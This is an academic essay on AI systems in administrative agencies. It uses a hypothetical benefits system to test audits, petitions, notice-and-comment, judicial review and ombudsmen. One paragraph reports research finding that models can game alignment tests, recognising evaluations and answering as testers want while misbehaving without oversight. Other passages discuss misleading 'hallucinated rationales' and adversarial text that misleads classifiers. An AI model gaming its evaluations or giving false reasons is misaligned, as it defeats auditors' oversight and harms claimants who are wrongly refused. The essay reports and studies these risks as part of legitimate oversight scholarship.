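Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that agencies undermine their legitimacy when they hand decisions to software their staff do not understand. Legislatures give agencies broad powers because agency staff have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that hands over its decisions in this way gives up both advantages, and with them much of the justification for its powers. Calo and Citron would accept tools that strengthen an agency's expertise.

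Their objection is strong against a system like the one in Arkansas, where nurses could no longer use their judgment to correct the formula. It is weaker against the choice of *w*. Medical expertise can help establish whether a claimant is able to work, but not how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful denial. If a named official chooses the weight openly and can explain it, automation may make the agency more accountable for that choice than it was before.

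### Caputo's proposals

Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, works out in more detail how administrative law could accommodate AI, and considers whether AI systems should help govern AI itself. He argues that agencies and AI systems pose a similar problem because both may know more than their overseers and may depart from the purposes they were given. He suggests that people should delegate to AI only for limited purposes and under clear guidance, and might reserve some decisions, such as military uses of autonomous AI, for humans or close human supervision. He also suggests that AI systems should have to consider public input and give reasons. For instance, an AI system might propose a threshold at which a company must test its models for dangerous capabilities, and an accountable person would decide whether to accept it. Caputo calls this analysis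 preliminary.

In his 2026 article, Caputo sorts administrative decisions into three types. High-volume decisions, such as benefits claims, apply fairly definite criteria to individual cases. Technical rulemaking, such as setting an air quality standard, combines scientific evidence, economic analysis and policy judgment. Value-laden tradeoffs, such as the balance between a drug's safety and patients' access to it, divide reasonable people even when they agree on the science.

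He expects AI to help most with high-volume decisions. For value-laden tradeoffs, he thinks it should set out the options and who would gain or lose from each, and leave the decision to people. Otherwise he sees a danger of "values laundering", in which an agency hides a contestable choice behind the apparent neutrality of an algorithm.

The benefits system fits two of these types. Each claim is a high-volume decision, but *w* is a value-laden tradeoff that affects all of them. An agency could class the whole system as routine and never ask the public about *w*. Caputo's plan partly guards against this by requiring agencies to explain in the record how they chose such parameters, including which error rates to tolerate and how much weight to give different factors. That requirement is probably the most valuable part of the plan for someone who disputes an aim.

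It would complement what he calls a Model and System Dossier, which an agency would add to the official record whenever it relied on a significant AI system. The dossier would describe what the system does, how much discretion human reviewers have and how often they use it, where the data came from, how the system performed in tests, what has changed since, and who is responsible. If a supplier claimed trade secrecy, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why. Challengers could use gaps in the dossier as grounds for a lawsuit.

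Caputo also proposes a new process whenever an agency makes a "material" change to a model. He would consider whether the change affects outcomes, the factors that drive decisions, particular groups of people or the system's basic design. The benefits example suggests that whether a change counts as material depends heavily on what is measured. Switching from A to B would cut total errors from 8,000 to 7,500, but the agency would also approve 6,500 fewer claims, including 3,000 from people entitled to the money. If 100,000 people apply each year, the approval rate would fall by 6.5 percentage points. Caputo's measures include approval rates, so his test could catch the switch, while a test of overall accuracy would show only a routine improvement.

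He is less clear about what should happen next. In one passage, he says the agency must update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, which he describes as less onerous than full notice and comment. In another, he argues that a model change that materially alters the standard in use has amended the rule, so the APA's ordinary amendment process should apply. The fuller process seems right for a change in *w*, because a new administration could make that change in software overnight. To get caseworkers to refuse more doubtful claims, it must issue guidance and persuade thousands of people to follow it.

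### Can an audit test an aim?

Under Caputo's last main proposal, "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored an AI system to a set standard and obtained independent verification, rather than try to decide whether the system reasoned correctly. If the agency had done so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable, although challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. Caputo would combine auditors inside agencies with external ones, such as inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A central body would review the systems with the greatest impact.

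An auditor who measured the benefits system's accuracy on 100,000 claims would report 92.0% for setting A and 92.5% for setting B. B would appear better only because accuracy counts every error equally. By using accuracy as the measure, the auditor would have adopted a weight of 1 without meaning to take sides.

An audit can do more if the agency has declared its weight. If officials announced that a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful payment, and the system was running at B, an auditor could report a weighted error total of 17,500 when 12,000 was achievable. That would show that the agency was not meeting its declared aim, but not whether three was the right weight. Caputo accepts that developers can align a system to the wrong objective. So that the choice of weight isn't treated as a technical matter, courts should probably defer to audits on how a system performs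 and review the weight separately, under the ordinary test of whether the agency explained its decision.

Agencies may also change how they measure performance when the results are poor. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, a California city that President Clinton praised in 1993 for managing its services by numerical targets. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights. When that did not help, it abandoned the overall measure.

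Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking, in which an agency reserves a random sample of cases for people to decide without the AI tool and compares the results. In the benefits example, this could show that caseworkers usually paid doubtful claims and the software usually refused them, which would expose a change of aim that nobody had announced. The comparison would not show which approach was better, and Engstrom and Ho concede that it has other weaknesses. Staff who are used to the software may decide cases the way it does, and those who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard to outperform it.

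A system that has learned to please graders may also treat an auditor as another grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could score highly on alignment tests and still behave badly when oversight is absent or flawed. They also found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Auditors would therefore be wise to examine real decisions after they are made, as well as test cases.

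### Petitions and comments when replies are cheap

No court has ruled on a system like this one, so any account of how the existing tools would work on it is an inference from cases about human agencies.

The right to petition seems to carry over with little change. A disability group could ask the agency to issue a rule that sets *w* at 3, and the agency would have to answer. The group would need to know that the weight exists and what its consequences are, which is a good reason to publish the dossier. The group's chances of success might not improve, because courts review refusals leniently.

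But AI could weaken the usual reason for refusing. Judges accept that an agency has "other priorities" largely because staff time is scarce. An agency that can use AI to estimate the effects of a new weight in an afternoon can hardly claim that it lacks the resources to do so. It could still say that its senior officials have more urgent decisions to make.

AI would also let the agency answer every petition within hours. That would end most lawsuits over delay, and many petitioners would welcome it. But the APA requires only a brief statement of grounds for a refusal, and a language model can write a plausible one even if no official has considered the request.

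The same problem would be worse for comments. Courts treat a missing answer to a significant comment as evidence that the agency overlooked the point. A complete set of answers used to be some evidence that the agency had considered the comments, because someone had to spend time writing each one. Today the FDA could generate a paragraph in seconds on whether its rule would destroy the whitefish trade, without changing the rule.

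Judges could respond by asking for evidence that is harder to fake. For the benefits system, the agency could rerun last year's claims with the weight a commenter proposed, publish the results, and name the official who considered them. Cheap computing makes it easy to generate empty replies, but it also makes reruns like this practical.

Objectors can use the same technology. Caputo suggests that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise and then answer each group. Repeated form letters would count as a sign of public concern but not as independent evidence. He would also have agencies verify that commenters are real people, though he accepts that techniques for detecting machine-written text are immature. The grouping software can also be manipulated. Engstrom and Ho note that a language-processing system can misclassify a document because of added text that makes no difference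 to a human reader, so a well-funded group might learn how to get its opponents' arguments put in the wrong group, where the agency would miss them.

Engstrom and Ho think public comment may be most useful on the cutoff between the two kinds of error, but they are much less confident that the law requires agencies to seek it. Whether a model counts as a rule that needs comment depends partly on how far it binds staff, and courts have ruled inconsistently. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit required comment on an EPA model for predicting hazardous waste, even though the agency called it only one tool among many. In 2007 the same court ruled that agreements suspending enforcement against livestock farms were not rules, although they left the EPA no discretion to enforce while they lasted.

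An agency can also take comments on a model without disclosing its cutoff. The Social Security Administration uses a model to pick out disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them faster. When it took comments on the procedure, it explained that the model would consider factors such as medical history and select claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability. It gave no further detail, so nobody could argue that the cutoff was too high. The agency running the hypothetical system might not have to take comments at all, because the APA exempts rules about benefits.

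The agency may retrain the model after even a good comment process has ended. The kidney committee published forecasts for each version of its formula before it chose one. An agency with an AI administrator would have to publish updated forecasts whenever a material change altered them.

### What judges could examine

A written objective could make an improper purpose easier to prove. If the agency had told its developers to minimise spending, and saving money was not one of the programme's statutory purposes, a judge could compare the instruction with the statute, much as the Conseil d'Etat compared the prefect's order with his safety powers. In the example, however, the statute names protecting public money as a purpose, so even a low weight on wrongful denials would serve a lawful purpose.

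The doctrine of improper purpose is hard to apply when training has produced an aim that nobody chose. If the system had learned to refuse claims merely because they were tedious to check, no official would have had an improper purpose. A challenger would do better to rely on the *State Farm* rule against considering improper factors, which does not obviously require anyone to have intended the result.

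Stated reasons may mislead the court as well. Caputo warns of "hallucinated rationales", plausible explanations that do not reflect what drove a decision. He points out that people also misreport their own reasons, but software allows a check that nobody can perform on a minister. Suppose a claimant is refused because, according to the decision letter, her medical evidence did not rule out desk work. An expert could run the same file again with stronger medical evidence and everything else unchanged. If the system still refused the claim, the stated reason was probably not what drove the decision. If it approved the claim, the stated reason would gain some support, although one test cannot rule out other influences.

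This check requires access to the system as it was when it made the decision. Engstrom and Ho list obstacles to this, including suppliers' trade secrets, privacy laws that protect the training data, and models that change between the decision and the trial. A claimant who wins usually gets only her own case corrected. Engstrom and Ho would let claimants in benefits cases seek a remedy for the systematic error too.

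Judges' power to interpret statutes should carry over best, since *Loper Bright* applies whether a lawyer or a language model wrote the agency's interpretation. But some of the *Skidmore* factors might lose their value. Thorough analysis once suggested that experts had spent time on a question, but software can produce a thorough memo in minutes. Consistency suggested that the experts had held to a view under pressure, and software can repeat a mistaken reading for years.

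Suppose the benefits statute also required the agency to resolve doubts in the applicant's favour. A judge could reasonably hold that a wrongful denial must count for more than a wrongful payment, so a weight of 1 would be unlawful. The agency could comply by raising the weight to 1.1. Setting B would still have the lower weighted total, at 8,000 against 8,200, so the system would keep refusing the same people even though the judge had corrected the agency's reading of the statute. A claim that 1.1 was too low would probably fail because the agency has discretion over the size of the weight.

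When a court orders a change, AI can make the ruling more effective. Caputo observes that correcting a shared system affects every later claim, while correcting one biased adjudicator on appeal does little for other people's cases. Past claims are harder to remedy, because cancelling every decision could leave huge numbers of people unsure of the status of their claims, including many the error never affected. He would therefore often let the decisions stand while the agency fixes the fault, but he accepts that a court may have to set them aside if the AI has systematically refused eligible people.

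### What would be left for an ombudsman

Ombudsmen might lose much of their ordinary work, because a reliable AI administrator would not misplace files or take two years to reply. Under a law like Britain's, where an ombudsman can question the merits of a decision only if there was maladministration, this reliability could also make the underlying choice harder to challenge.

An ombudsman could still plausibly find maladministration if officials never considered what the system's cutoff of 0.5 meant and used it only because the supplier had set it. But this ground for complaint is narrow, since the department could remove it by discussing the cutoff, keeping it at 0.5 and recording why.

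Complaints would also arrive one at a time. Under setting B, 5,000 people would each see only their own refusal, and none could tell that the system refuses far more eligible people than it would under A. An ombudsman who can act without a complaint, as in Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia, could examine a large sample of closed cases and find the pattern. The ombudsman would need technical staff and direct access to the system's records. Officials could mislead an ombudsman who lacked that access, as they did over Robodebt.

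Engstrom and Ho suggest an oversight board inside each agency, which they compare to an ombudsman. Unlike Britain's ombudsman, the board could review a tool before the agency adopted it and recommend changes to its design. Its members could include academics and disability-rights groups, who might well ask why the tool treats a wrongful denial as no worse than a wrongful payment. The board would need money and staff time, and Engstrom and Ho doubt that it could follow every operational detail. It would also depend on the agency it was meant to question. Congress could require such a board by statute, but that might not protect it, since Congress had also required the three oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security.
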